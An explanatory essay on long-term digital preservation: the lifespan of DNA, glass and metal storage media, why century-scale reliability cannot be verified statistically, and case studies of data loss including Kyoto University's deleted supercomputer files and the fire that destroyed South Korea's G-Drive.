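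*Large‐Scale Distribution of Physical Data Using DNA‐of‐Things Technology in Newspaper Printing* describes a project to print Germany's constitution, encoded in DNA, in newspaper ink. The team compressed the text, translated it into DNA letters and ordered the strands from Twist Bioscience. They then used PCR, a reaction that copies DNA, to turn 88 nanograms into 200 micrograms. They sealed the DNA in silica particles, which protected about 85% of it, and mixed the particles into the ink. To recover a text, a laboratory dissolves the silica, reads the strands with a sequencing machine, sorts them by address and corrects the errors. Temple University (2026) reported that independent researchers had recovered the entire Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, from DNA without an error.

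Even when dried, bare DNA has a half-life of months to a few years in ordinary air, mostly because water breaks the chain, according to *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage*. How long DNA lasts therefore depends on its packaging.

Coudy, Colotte and colleagues (2021), in *Long term conservation of DNA at ambient temperature*, tested steel capsules made by Imagene, the company where most of them worked. They dried human DNA in small glass inserts, put the inserts in the capsules under argon and helium, and welded the lids shut with a laser. They heated 47 capsules to between 100 and 140°C for two minutes to two days. To count the breaks, they ran PCR on a stretch of 1,064 letters and on one of 93. PCR can copy a stretch only if it is unbroken, and a long stretch is more likely to contain a break, so the ratio of the two results gives the rate of breakage.

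The rates followed the Arrhenius law with an activation energy, the barrier expressed per mole of material, of 197 kilojoules per mole. With R as the gas constant and temperatures in kelvin, the comparison with room temperature is

```
rate at 100°C / rate at 25°C = e^[(E/R) × (1/298.15 − 1/373.15)]
                             = e^(23,700 × 0.000674)
                             ≈ 8.7 million
```

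An hour at 100°C does as much damage to DNA as nearly a thousand years at 25°C. Coudy and colleagues calculated that half of all 150-letter strands would still be unbroken after 38,000 years at room temperature.

The calculation assumes that the reaction that dominates at 100°C also dominates at 25°C. A second reaction could also cut the chain at 1% of the speed of the first at 100°C, and the experiment would not have picked it up. If its activation energy were 100 kilojoules per mole, about the lowest figure they cite for DNA in solution, cooling to 25°C would slow it by a factor of only about 3,300, compared with 8.7 million for the first reaction. The second reaction would then be 26 times as fast as the first, and the half-life would fall from 38,000 years to about 1,400. De Vries and colleagues point out an opposite error, in which a test would underestimate the life of a medium because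 heat generally lowers the energy barrier itself.

The experiment also left out the capsule. A half-life of 38,000 years holds only if the weld keeps out water for that long, and nobody has heated capsules to find out when welds begin to leak. In a real-time test, DNA concentration had not fallen after 18 months, according to *DNA Preservation in Vertebrate Samples*. PCR can also miss chemical damage that changes a letter without breaking the chain. Coudy and colleagues reply that such damage is much slower, and that another group found no more reading errors than usual in DNA kept at 85°C for four weeks.

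The best-known claim for DNA comes from Robert Grass and colleagues, who sealed it in silica in 2015. They calculated that the data could survive 2,000 years at 9.4°C or two million years at −18°C, according to *DNA storage* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2020). *DNA Data Storage* reports that the DNA was stable after 35 days at 65°C in one of their tests. Using the activation energy of 155 kilojoules per mole that Coudy and colleagues cite for silica particles, those 35 days are equivalent to about 150 years at 25°C, or nearly 5,000 at 9.4°C. Cooling from 9.4 to −18°C slows decay by a further factor of roughly 1,200, which explains the increase from thousands of years to millions. But a freezer needs electricity, so the larger figure depends on upkeep unless the DNA is stored in ground that stays frozen naturally.

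Other ways of packing DNA in silica do far worse. *DNA storage* (2025), a review of medical uses, gives a half-life of only 20 to 90 years at 20°C when the DNA is layered with a polymer to fit more in. Liquid samples decay faster still. In an ageing test described in *DNA diamond formulates a decomposable composite letter constellation model*, they lost between 31% and 47% of their DNA in about two hours at 80 to 95°C.

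### DNA that has already aged for thousands of years

Old bones show how DNA decays over periods too long for laboratory experiments. Biologists measured the DNA in 158 leg bones of the moa, an extinct flightless bird, from three sites in New Zealand less than five kilometres apart. The bones were between about 600 and 8,000 years old and had lain at around 13°C. Half of the remaining 242-letter stretches of DNA broke every 521 years. At the same rate per letter, the 150-letter strands used to store data would have a half-life of about 840 years.

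Earlier experiments on DNA in mildly acidic water, extrapolated to the same temperature, had predicted decay almost 400 times faster than was measured in bone. Bone is less acidic, and its mineral protects DNA. After allowing for both, the prediction came within about a factor of two of the measurement. The Arrhenius law therefore held up over thousands of years, which is encouraging, but a test under slightly wrong conditions can be off by a factor of hundreds.

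Burial conditions matter so much that they can hide the effect of time. Age explained only about 39% of the variation among the moa bones. In *Ancient DNA preservation in the Caribbean*, Ramos-Madrigal, Iraeta-Orbegozo and colleagues (2026) found no clear link between age and preservation across 102 dated samples from 22 sites, but they did find one among 11 skull bones from a single site in Cuba. They estimated that DNA decays about four times faster in the Caribbean than in temperate regions and 14 times faster than in subpolar ones, and they expect little DNA to survive in Caribbean remains much older than 5,000 years. DNA decays nearly eight times faster in dried plants kept in museum collections than in moa bone, according to *Patterns of aDNA damage through time and environments*.

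Imagene's capsules would have to preserve DNA better than all of these. The calculated rate of DNA breakage in the capsules at 25°C is about 45 times lower than the rate measured in moa bone at 13°C. That is plausible for DNA with no water around it, but no ancient sample has been free of water the whole time.

### A vial for 2276

On July 4, 2026, the Library of Congress placed data stored in DNA in a time capsule in Philadelphia that is to stay shut until July 4, 2276. The DNA is in a metal vial about as tall as an American quarter. Congress had asked the Library in 2024 to study the technology. The Library worked with the University of Washington to encode digital copies of items from its collections, including Thomas Jefferson's rough draft of the Declaration of Independence, recordings made in 1890 in the Passamaquoddy language, and the proceedings of Congress from 1789 to 1824 (Zongker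 and Fiscella 2026, *America's Time Capsule … for 2276*).

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, built the capsule from stainless steel and designed a bell jar to go over it. NIST's *America's Time Capsule* (2026) identifies water as the biggest threat. Like a diving bell, the jar traps a pocket of air that keeps water away from the capsule. Stainless steel dates only from about 1911, so its track record is less than half as long as the capsule must last.

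The vial comes with a small chip that holds instructions for decoding the DNA, and the chip has to last as long as the DNA. If it stores the instructions as electric charge, like a flash drive, they will be gone long before 2276, whereas engraved text could be read with only a microscope. Nobody will check the chip or the DNA for 250 years. In this case little would be lost if either failed, since the Library still has the originals and its ordinary digital copies.

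### Metal, ceramic and film

Other projects write marks large enough to see under magnification. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, made a nickel disc that holds 13,000 pages about more than 1,500 languages. The pages are printed in tiny letters that a reader can magnify and read without decoding. De Vries and colleagues point out that the surface scratches easily, so the disc needs a case, and that repeated reading might wear it down.

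Several companies sell or are developing durable media. *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements* (Tadic, 2026), a talk by the head of a preservation company, lists Cerabyte, which has worked on ceramic since 2022, and DOTS, a metal-alloy medium that dates from 2010. The developers all promise that their media will last hundreds or thousands of years. They base these promises on the properties of the materials, because none of the projects is more than 16 years old.

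Piql, a Norwegian company, stores data as patterns of dots on photographic film. In July 2020 GitHub, a website where programmers share code, put 186 reels of this film, holding 21 terabytes of public source code, in a former coal mine on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago. The archive, called the Arctic Code Vault, is meant to last 1,000 years. The permafrost keeps the mine cold without power for as long as the ground stays frozen. The vault is the closest existing parallel to a buried archive of safeguard code. So far it has shown that an organisation can write and store a large body of code on film.

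### Damage that nobody repairs

Tadic objects to storing data and then ignoring it. Archivists learn to distrust any copy they have not checked recently, and she asks how they would know that a new medium had not changed, or that the machine had written it correctly. The second worry has some basis, since most studies of new optical media do not report the raw error rate (the share of bits misread before correction), according to *High-fidelity six-dimensional optical data storage* (2026). A custodian can catch writing errors by reading each plate back before storing it. Later damage is harder to deal with because a write-once medium cannot be rewritten in place.

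Proponents can reply that error-correcting codes cover small scratches and that spare plates cover the loss of a whole one. But spare plates work much less well if nobody replaces those that are lost. For example, suppose fire, theft, building work and plain forgetting destroy one plate in ten every century, independently of the others. This is how many plates a custodian would need at the start to have a 99% chance that at least one survives:

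| Years | Plates, if nobody replaces lost ones | Plates, if someone replaces lost ones every century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 36 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 892 | 4 |
| 10,000 | about 173,000 | 4 |

The number of untended plates needed grows exponentially with time, but only logarithmically if lost plates are replaced, as in Sandberg and Armstrong's calculation. The number of untended plates needed is also very sensitive to the accident rate. If only one plate in a hundred were lost each century, 11 would be enough for 10,000 years. Proponents therefore need a place where accidents are that rare, and ageing tests provide no evidence about accident rates.

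As the table also shows, a durable medium helps most by lengthening the time between maintenance visits. An archive on tape has to migrate its data every seven to ten years, but four glass plates would need a visit only once a century. An institution could be badly run for decades, or close and reopen, and still be in time to replace a lost plate.

### Who would pay, and who could read it

Durable media have not found a market. Black told the Library of Congress's March 2026 storage meeting that Microsoft had finished its eight-year research project in 2025 and had published the work so that others could build on it. He said there was a viable route to a product and that the laser was the only obstacle.

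Rosenthal argues that femtosecond lasers will become cheap only if they sell in large numbers, and that archives are too small a market to create that demand. In 2021, makers of LTO tape earned $0.51 billion, while makers of hard disks earned $28 billion. Only the biggest cloud companies could use a system like Silica, and they would hesitate to trust their archives to a competitor's technology. Rosenthal admires the project and thinks it had the best chance of any rival to tape, but he predicts it will fail commercially.

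He also gives a more general reason, that buyers discount future savings. Suppose a glass archive saves a dollar a year in upkeep forever, and money earns 4% interest. Those savings are worth $25 today. The first century accounts for about $24.50 of that, so the next 9,900 years add only about 50 cents. A buyer who reasons this way will pay almost nothing extra for a medium that lasts 10,000 years instead of 100.

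Lauhoff and Shahidi concluded that no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash would appear within ten years. They note that the industry dropped OD-3, an archival optical disc, in 2023, and they describe DNA as slow and expensive, with a long way to go. As IBM tape specialists they have an interest in the answer, but Rosenthal, who isn't one, shares their view of the difficulties. DNA needs no power in storage, but *Computational Frameworks, System-Level Platforms, and Emerging Trends in DNA Data Storage* points out that writing and reading it take energy and materials, which count towards the total. The agenda in the Library of Congress's *Designing Storage Architectures for Digital Collections* (2026) lists talks by companies still developing glass, ceramic, metal and DNA storage, including one on a possible international standard.

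Most of this concerns archives measured in petabytes. An institution that wanted to preserve one page of rules, or even a few gigabytes of safeguard code, could pay a laboratory to write a few plates whatever the price per terabyte. Market failure would affect it later, when somebody wanted to read the plates. If no industry made Silica readers, a future custodian would have to build one, and would also need the machine-learning model that turns the images into bits, or a way to train another. This is one reason Tadic wants several companies to develop any new medium, and wants customers to be able to own the reading equipment and read data written on a competitor's machine.

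One answer is to make reading simpler. De Vries and colleagues suggested storing data at several densities on one disc, with the coarsest visible to the naked eye, and including plans for a reading device. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* reports work on glass marked with QR patterns for direct reading. Advocates of DNA storage add that medicine will always need sequencing machines, so there will be equipment to read the archives.

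The example page is short enough to avoid the problem, because an engraver could cut its 3,000 characters into a metal sheet in letters large enough to read without equipment. The AI system would still run from ordinary memory, and people would use the sheet to check the working copy. If the institution amended the rules, it would have to engrave a new sheet and make sure later readers knew which one was in force.

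## The case that century-scale reliability can never be verified

Engineers calculate the lifespans of glass plates, or of files kept in five copies, from short tests and assumed error rates. Rosenthal (2010) argues in *Bit Preservation* that such calculations cannot justify confidence even for a century, because no affordable experiment could check them. He was answering archivists who thought that keeping the bits was a solved problem. He suggested that anyone who believes this should be able to offer at least an even chance of keeping a petabyte undamaged for a hundred years.

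### What a mean time to data loss leaves out

Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, advertised a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years for its ST5800 storage system. This means that if someone ran a great many of these systems and averaged the times until each first lost data, the result should be 2.4 million years.

Such an average is a poor guide to data loss in the first century. Rosenthal imagines ten systems, of which three lose data in the first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million. The average is the 2.4 million years Sun advertised, but a buyer would have a 30% chance of losing data within a year. Sun's terms of sale disclaimed all liability for lost data.

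Mean time to data loss also doesn't measure how much data is lost. If one petabyte system loses everything once in a million years and another loses a kilobyte once in a thousand years, the first has a mean time to data loss a thousand times longer, but on average it loses a billion times as much data per year.

No one had run the systems long enough to measure the average, either. To show what that would take, Rosenthal imagined a company that sells 20,000 systems a year for ten years, at $50,000 each, and monitors every one for its ten-year working life. After 20 years, the company would have sold $10 billion worth of systems and collected 2 million system-years of data. Rosenthal puts the chance of seeing even one loss in that time at 17%. The chance would be 57% if the failure rate were constant, but seeing one loss, or none, could hardly confirm a figure of 2.4 million years.

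The published figures come from simulations. A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, simulated a ten-petabyte archive called Pergamum and estimated a mean time to data loss of about 1,400 years. Data losses were so rare in the simulation that it ran very slowly and produced few data points. The team assumed that disks fail independently and that the software has no bugs, and it left out human error. By one account, operator error caused three quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years. Because omissions like these make losses look rarer than they are, Rosenthal uses such results only to set the minimum rate of loss to expect.

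### How long each bit would have to last

Rosenthal proposed a different measure, the bit half-life, which is the time after which a stored bit has an even chance of having flipped. He treated bits like radioactive atoms, each with the same small, constant chance of flipping, whatever happens to the others. If H is the half-life, the chance that N bits all survive for t years is

```
2^(−t/H) × 2^(−t/H) × ... (N times)  =  2^(−N·t/H)
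```

The probability that all N bits survive for t years is one half when each bit's half-life, H, equals N × t. A petabyte has 8 × 10^15 bits, so an even chance of keeping every bit intact for 100 years requires a half-life of 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

To check the requirement in one year, someone would have to watch about a thousand one-petabyte systems, an exabyte in total. If the systems only just met the requirement, about seven of their 8 × 10^18 bits would flip that year (Rosenthal says five). The equipment comparing the data with the original would need an error rate below one in 10^19 comparisons. At the San Diego centre's 2007 prices, keeping an exabyte on disk for a year would have cost about $1.5 billion.

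Replacing the equipment every five years does not cut the reliability requirement to a twentieth, because the bits still spend a hundred years in storage and each move can add errors. Rosenthal concluded that bit preservation was "in a very specific sense an unsolvable problem", meaning that an archive might have a good enough system but could not confirm this in time to benefit.

### What CERN and NetApp found

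Rosenthal used two field studies to gauge how far real storage fell short in 2007 and 2008. In one, at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a program wrote large files to many of the data stores and checked them over six months. Most of the stores were RAID arrays, groups of disks that hold enough extra data to survive the failure of a disk. The program wrote about 97 petabytes and found 192 megabytes of silent corruption. About two thirds of that was permanent, meaning that rereading the data did not return the correct values.

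Rosenthal calculated from this that the bit half-life was at most about 200 million years. Storing a petabyte for a century needs a half-life of 8 × 10^17 years, so he put the shortfall at a factor of at least a billion. The example page of rules, at 24,000 bits, is much less demanding. If it were kept in a single store of this quality for 1,000 years, it would have about an 8% chance of containing an error.

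In theory, five independent copies with CERN's error rate and a majority vote once a year would have a half-life of about 10^24 years, two million times what a petabyte needs. Rosenthal doubted that real systems would behave as calculated. CERN's stores already had redundancy and still corrupted data. He also cited a study that examined the full range of RAID designs then in use and found flaws that could lead to data loss in every one.

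*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008), the larger study, followed 1.53 million disks for up to 41 months from January 2004. It used records from NetApp, a maker of storage systems. NetApp's systems store a checksum with every four-kilobyte block and scrub each group of disks about once every two weeks on average.

The team found about 400,000 blocks that did not match their checksums. At least one such block developed on 0.86% of the cheaper disks, compared with 0.065% of the more expensive ones. About 8% of the mismatches were found only while a system was rebuilding a failed disk from the others. That is the worst time to find one, because the rebuild is already using the spare data that would normally repair it. *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2024) adds that an undetected error can spread during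 a rebuild.

Checksums did not catch every error. NetApp's engineers knew of cases in which a disk reported writing a block but never wrote it. The old block still matched its old checksum, so the system needed other checks to detect the error, such as confirming which file the block belonged to or comparing the block with the redundant data on the other disks.

### Errors that come in clusters

Bairavasundaram and colleagues also found that errors were not independent. The 400,000 bad blocks fell on only 3,855 disks. If they had landed at random, about 350,000 disks would have had at least one. Half of the affected disks had three or fewer bad blocks, while one had 33,000. Mismatches on different disks in the same storage system also tended to occur together.

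Jackson, who writes about digital preservation, objects in his notes *Beating Bit-Rot* that the half-life model treats bits as unrelated, which makes its results look strange. He argues that the chance of losing data need not grow with the amount stored. He thinks the real uncertainty comes from disasters, which have almost nothing to do with errors in single bits.

Rosenthal had conceded that real errors cluster, but thought this strengthened his case, since a good half-life would then be necessary but not sufficient. That is true when one cause damages several copies, but mostly false for a single copy. If the average error rate stays the same, clustered errors leave more disks untouched, so a petabyte is more likely to survive intact than the half-life suggests. Jackson's objection therefore weakens the billionfold figure, but it doesn't make reliability easier to verify, because disasters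 are even harder to test for than flipped bits.

### Eleven nines

Storage has grown so much since 2010 that a company of Amazon's size no longer needs special equipment to run Rosenthal's test. Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, opened in 2006 with room for about a petabyte. In March 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported in *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what’s next* that S3 held more than 500 trillion objects (stored files) and hundreds of exabytes. AWS also says that its software continuously inspects every byte and starts a repair when it finds signs of damage. At 200 exabytes, S3 accumulates Rosenthal's exabyte-year in less than two days.

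AWS has not published what those inspections find. It says S3 is designed for 99.999999999% durability a year, or "eleven nines". Wasabi, a smaller competitor, makes the same claim for itself, AWS and Microsoft in *11 nines durability*. Taken literally, the figure means a stored object has one chance in 100 billion of disappearing in a year. At that rate S3 would lose about 5,000 objects a year, although AWS says it runs the service to lose none. AWS says the figure reflects how many copies it keeps and how much repair capacity it has. *Amazon S3 Features* lists a service agreement for availability, meaning access to the data, but only a design target for durability.

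Eleven nines would fall slightly short of Rosenthal's standard if the petabyte consisted of one-megabyte objects, roughly the average size in S3. The expected loss over a century would be one object out of a billion, so the chance of losing none would be about 37%. If the same petabyte were stored as one-gigabyte objects, the chance would be 99.9%. The number of nines, like a mean time to data loss, therefore means little unless the buyer knows how much data each loss destroys.

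AWS can't quickly verify eleven nines by counting objects, because objects in the same buildings are not separate trials. If they were, about 300 billion object-years without a loss would support the claim with 95% confidence, and S3 accumulates that many in about five hours. S3 is designed to withstand losing the data in two facilities at once, and in March 2026 drone strikes put two of the three zones in one of its Middle Eastern regions offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

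### What a clean record can show

The 300 billion comes from a general rule. Suppose each trial fails with probability p and a tester sees no failures in n trials. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It drops to 5% when np is about 3, so

```
trials needed, with no failures  ≈  3 / p
```

Medical researchers use the same rule. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, though it may not be zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten patients, compared with 30% under the rule.

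In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini applied this kind of reasoning to computers that people's lives depend on, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Critical aircraft systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

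They preferred a method that starts with the observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. For an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

For an observer without strong prior beliefs, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take 19,000 hours without failure. An observer can be more confident only by starting with strong beliefs, and then the confidence comes mostly from those beliefs. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the median time to failure is a million hours must have believed something close to that beforehand.

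At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight should fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one unit until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 units would still take 114 years. They added that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that testing can hardly show reliability this high.

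### A small file is easier, up to a point

Rosenthal chose a petabyte because collections of that size already existed. Safeguard code or a value specification could be far smaller. Suppose an institution wants to keep one megabyte (8 million bits) for 1,000 years, with at most one chance in a million that any bit flips. The half-life it needs is

```
H  =  0.693 × N × t / risk
   =  0.693 × 8,000,000 × 1,000 / 0.000001
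   ≈  5.5 × 10^15 years
```

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. That is about 1/144 of the half-life that the petabyte needs, even though the file must last ten times as long and with much better odds.

The test is affordable too. By the rule of three, the institution would need to observe about three petabyte-years without a flipped bit, which it could do by watching three petabytes for a year. At the 2026 disk price of about $15 a terabyte, the drives would cost $45,000, or $225,000 if the test system kept five copies of everything. For the example page of rules, the institution would need to watch only nine terabytes for a year, and that much data fits on one modern hard drive.

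Losing the whole archive is a different matter, because the unit of evidence is then an archive, not a bit. This is how much flawless experience each goal would take, at 95% confidence:

| Goal | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| No flipped bit in the page for 1,000 years, risk one in a million | 9 terabyte-years |
| No flipped bit in a megabyte for 1,000 years, risk one in a million | 3 petabyte-years |
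| No loss of the archive for 1,000 years, risk one in a million | 3 billion archive-years |
| No loss of the archive for 1,000 years, risk 1% | 300,000 archive-years |
| No loss of the archive for 100 years, risk 5% | 6,000 archive-years |

A thousand archives would take three million years to provide what the third row requires. Storage companies can run millions of drives at once, but nobody can run that many archives.

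Even the first two rows are optimistic, because they count every clean bit as a separate piece of evidence. Three petabytes fill about 150 drives of 20 terabytes. Suppose a defect ruins one drive in a thousand each year. A one-year test on 150 drives would have an 86% chance of missing it, but a single copy of a file kept on such drives would have a 63% chance of being ruined within 1,000 years. Defective processors can also cause clustered errors, since *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) found that they keep producing wrong results. The test therefore gives good evidence about random bit flips but much weaker evidence about rare faults that destroy a lot of data at once.

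### Testing the parts

Engineers can measure how often each part of a system fails and use those rates to calculate how often the whole system will. Finnveden used this method to get a one in 10^15 chance of losing five sites on the same day. The figure for a single site is easy to test, because 3,000 site-days without a loss would show that the daily risk is below 0.1%, and five sites would collect those in under two years. The weak point is multiplying the five risks together, which is correct only if the sites fail independently.

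Butler and Finelli showed how misleading it can be to assume that failures are independent, using software that runs three separately written versions of a program and takes a majority vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them should fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, perhaps because the programmers made similar mistakes. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of no joint failure, so the engineers would conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. To find out how often the versions fail together, they would have to test them together, which takes as long as testing any other system with such a low failure rate.

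### Speeding up the clock

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that rarely runs but runs quickly. If it takes one input a month and each test lasts a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could establish the required reliability. They set this exception aside because a flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, but an archive fits it. An archive that scrubs a file once a month runs the scrubbing program on it 12,000 times in 1,000 years. To keep the total risk to one in a million, the program must fail no more than once in 12 billion runs, and showing that takes 36 billion runs without a failure. If a computer could scrub a one-megabyte file 1,000 times a second, a hundred computers would finish in about four days.

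The tester would have to damage the copies on purpose, a method engineers call fault injection. It finds real problems, including one that *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (Borrill, 2026) describes. When a program asks the Linux operating system to put data safely on disk, the request can fail. Researchers who caused such failures found that several Linux file systems then marked the data as saved, although it had never reached the disk. A program that tried again could get a report of success. The developers of PostgreSQL, a database, had relied on trying again, and changed their software to shut down instead. An archive that retried in the same way could record a good copy that did not exist.

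Fault injection covers only the kinds of damage the tester thinks of. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computers had made much longer tests practical. The main doubt was now about the testing equipment, including the program that checks whether each result is correct. If that program misses a certain kind of error, billions of clean runs will not reveal it.

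### Proving the software correct

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including ones nobody thought to test. AWS uses automated proofs in S3 to check that a set of consistency properties still holds when engineers change the part that keeps track of objects.

Littlewood and Strigini raised two problems with proofs in 1993. A proof can contain mistakes, although they expected better techniques to reduce these greatly. More seriously, a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a proof that a scrubbing program always repairs a damaged copy might assume that a disk which reports a successful write has written the data. NetApp's engineers had seen disks that reported success without writing the data.

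In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini added that a proof can support the claim that a program contains no faults, in which case it never fails, however long it runs. Testing supports a claim about how often the program fails, and even a small failure rate adds up over time. If a custodian is 99.9% sure that a scrubbing program is perfect, the risk from its faults is at most 0.1%, whether the file has to last a century or a million years. Proof therefore suits long-lived records particularly well, and a program that compares a few copies of one file is small enough to be a good candidate for it. But somebody still has to justify the 99.9%, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

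### Learning from a track record

The remaining evidence is past success, which Littlewood and Strigini found supports only modest claims. If an observer knows only that a method has worked n times out of n, the chance that it works the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an archive that has completed five migrations without loss, that chance is 6 in 7. The chance that the next 100 migrations all succeed is only 6 in 106, or about 6%.

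This argument is too pessimistic, because archivists have evidence besides a system's past record. They know why a migration works, and they compare checksums after each one. But changes to the system also weaken the record. After a program is repaired, direct evidence about the new version must be gathered from scratch, since the repair may have introduced a new fault. Since 2006, AWS has rewritten all the code that handles requests to S3, so 20 years of good service are better evidence of the company's engineering than of the reliability of the software now running. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

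Modest goals can still be tested. The last row of the table requires 6,000 archive-years, which 200 archives could supply in 30 years. If none of them lost its holdings, that would justify 95% confidence that a similar archive has at least a 95% chance of lasting a century, assuming that conditions stay similar. The sample would have to include archives that have since closed, because a survey of survivors would miss the failures. Archives would also have to report losses honestly. Rosenthal wrote in 2010 that organisations were very reluctant to admit losing data, and proposed an anonymous system for reporting losses, modelled on NASA's system for aviation incidents.

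## The case that records last only while someone looks after them

In the 1980s the Society of American Archivists replaced the phrase "permanent records" with "records of enduring value" because its members had accepted that they could not conserve everything forever (Dearborn and Meister, 2017, *Failure as process*). Many people who look after digital collections think of preservation as continuous work by an organisation with staff and a budget, and expect a record to last until that work stops. They expect to lose data mainly through mistakes, neglect and unpaid bills, and much less through worn-out media.

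People who run large data centres seem to agree. Free Government Information's *Biggest Causes of Loss of Digitial Information?* reports that, according to Rosenthal, most people attribute data loss to equipment failure, obsolescence and natural disasters, while these operators attribute it to their own errors, external and internal attacks, and the economic or organisational failure of the institution.

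### Mistakes by people with access

There is little evidence for the estimate that operator error caused three quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Rosenthal got it from a private communication in 2008 and gave no counts. The figure is a share of incidents, so it doesn't show how much data each one destroyed.

Human error can also account for a high share of losses because the equipment is reliable. Suppose a centre suffers ten losses a decade from broken equipment and ten from mistakes. If better disks and codes cut the equipment losses to three, the share from mistakes rises from half to about three quarters, although the staff make as many mistakes as before.

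Extra copies help little if one person can delete them all. In June 2021 a staff error at North Carolina State University's libraries deleted 35 terabytes of special collections along with the only backup, according to APTrust's *Lessons from the Frontlines* (2025). APTrust stores copies for other institutions, so it benefits from promoting this lesson, but the mistake would not have deleted a copy held elsewhere.

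Six months later, the backup program on Kyoto University's supercomputer deleted 34 million of its users' files, about 77 terabytes, over two days, according to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021). HPE, which supplied the system, had replaced its script for deleting old log files with a new version while the old one was running. The computer continued from the middle of the new script, so it skipped the settings at the start, including the name of the folder to clean. HPE accepted "100% responsibility", according to BestHub's *How a HPE Update Erased 77 TB of Kyoto University Research Data*.

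The deletion affected 14 research groups, four of which could not restore their files from backup. The script removed only files unchanged for 11 days. That rule is sensible for logs, but it would delete almost every file in an archive.

In May 2024, Google's software deleted part of the cloud system used by UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google Cloud staff had left one setting blank when they set up that part a year earlier, which gave it a one-year term, and the software deleted it when the term ended. UniSuper and Google said at the time that the fund had kept duplicates in two places, that the deletion had removed both, and that backups with another provider had made recovery possible. Google later described the damage more narrowly, as the loss of one private cloud spread over two zones of a single region, and said that backups in its own storage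 service had also survived. Members went about a week without access to their accounts.

A duplicate that automatically copies every change will also copy a deletion. A separate backup under someone else's control protects the record much better. If an institution makes a mistake that destroys all its copies once every 200 years on average, its record has less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If two such institutions each hold the record, make their mistakes independently and restore each other's losses within a month, the record has about a 99.6% chance of lasting that long.

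### South Korea's G-Drive

The National Information Resources Service in Daejeon runs computer systems for the South Korean government. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire there while workers were moving batteries out of a server room. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down the rest. One of the destroyed systems was G-Drive, where the government had told civil servants to keep their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup.

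Reports of how many people used it range from 125,000 to 750,000. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* gives 125,000 actual users, while its *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) gives 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies. The larger of these two figures seems to include everyone with an account, and the smaller only those who stored something. The 750,000 in some early reports is close to the size of the whole national civil service. With 125,000 users, the average is about seven gigabytes each, well within the 30-gigabyte limit.

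The estimates in pages differ even more. The same newspaper's figure of 22 trillion pages would mean 38 bytes per page, less than a line of text. BEST Magazine, which covers the battery industry, reports about 450 billion sheets, or 1,900 bytes each, a plausible amount for plain text.

An official told reporters that G-Drive had been too large to back up. That is hard to accept, because the Library of Congress keeps three copies of a collection 39 times as large. At 2026 prices from IBM's tape specialists, cartridges for G-Drive's 858 terabytes would cost about $1,700 and disks about $13,000, though drives, software and staff would add substantially to that. At the slower speed planned for the 34-petabyte tape migration, a first full copy would have taken 15 days. G-Drive's slow hardware might have stretched that to months, but the drive had been in use for seven years.

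The other 95 destroyed systems had backups, online or offline. The government had every system running again by 30 December, 95 days after the fire. Within a week of the fire, officials had given up on recovering the G-Drive files, except for formally approved documents, which a separate system called Onnara also kept. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because it had required staff to store everything on G-Drive. It tried to reconstruct its work from emails, printouts and files left on office computers.

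A government committee on AI strategy, 국가인공지능전략위원회, traced the neglect back years in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). When the centre opened in 2005, its batteries were in a separate basement room. Managers later put batteries in the server rooms. They began moving them out in 2024, after a fire at a private data centre had shown the danger, and the Daejeon fire started during that work.

State auditors found that unlicensed subcontractors did the work without fully cutting the power (Financial News, *BAI*, 2026). Five months earlier, an official had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026). The auditors put the total damage from the fire at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million.

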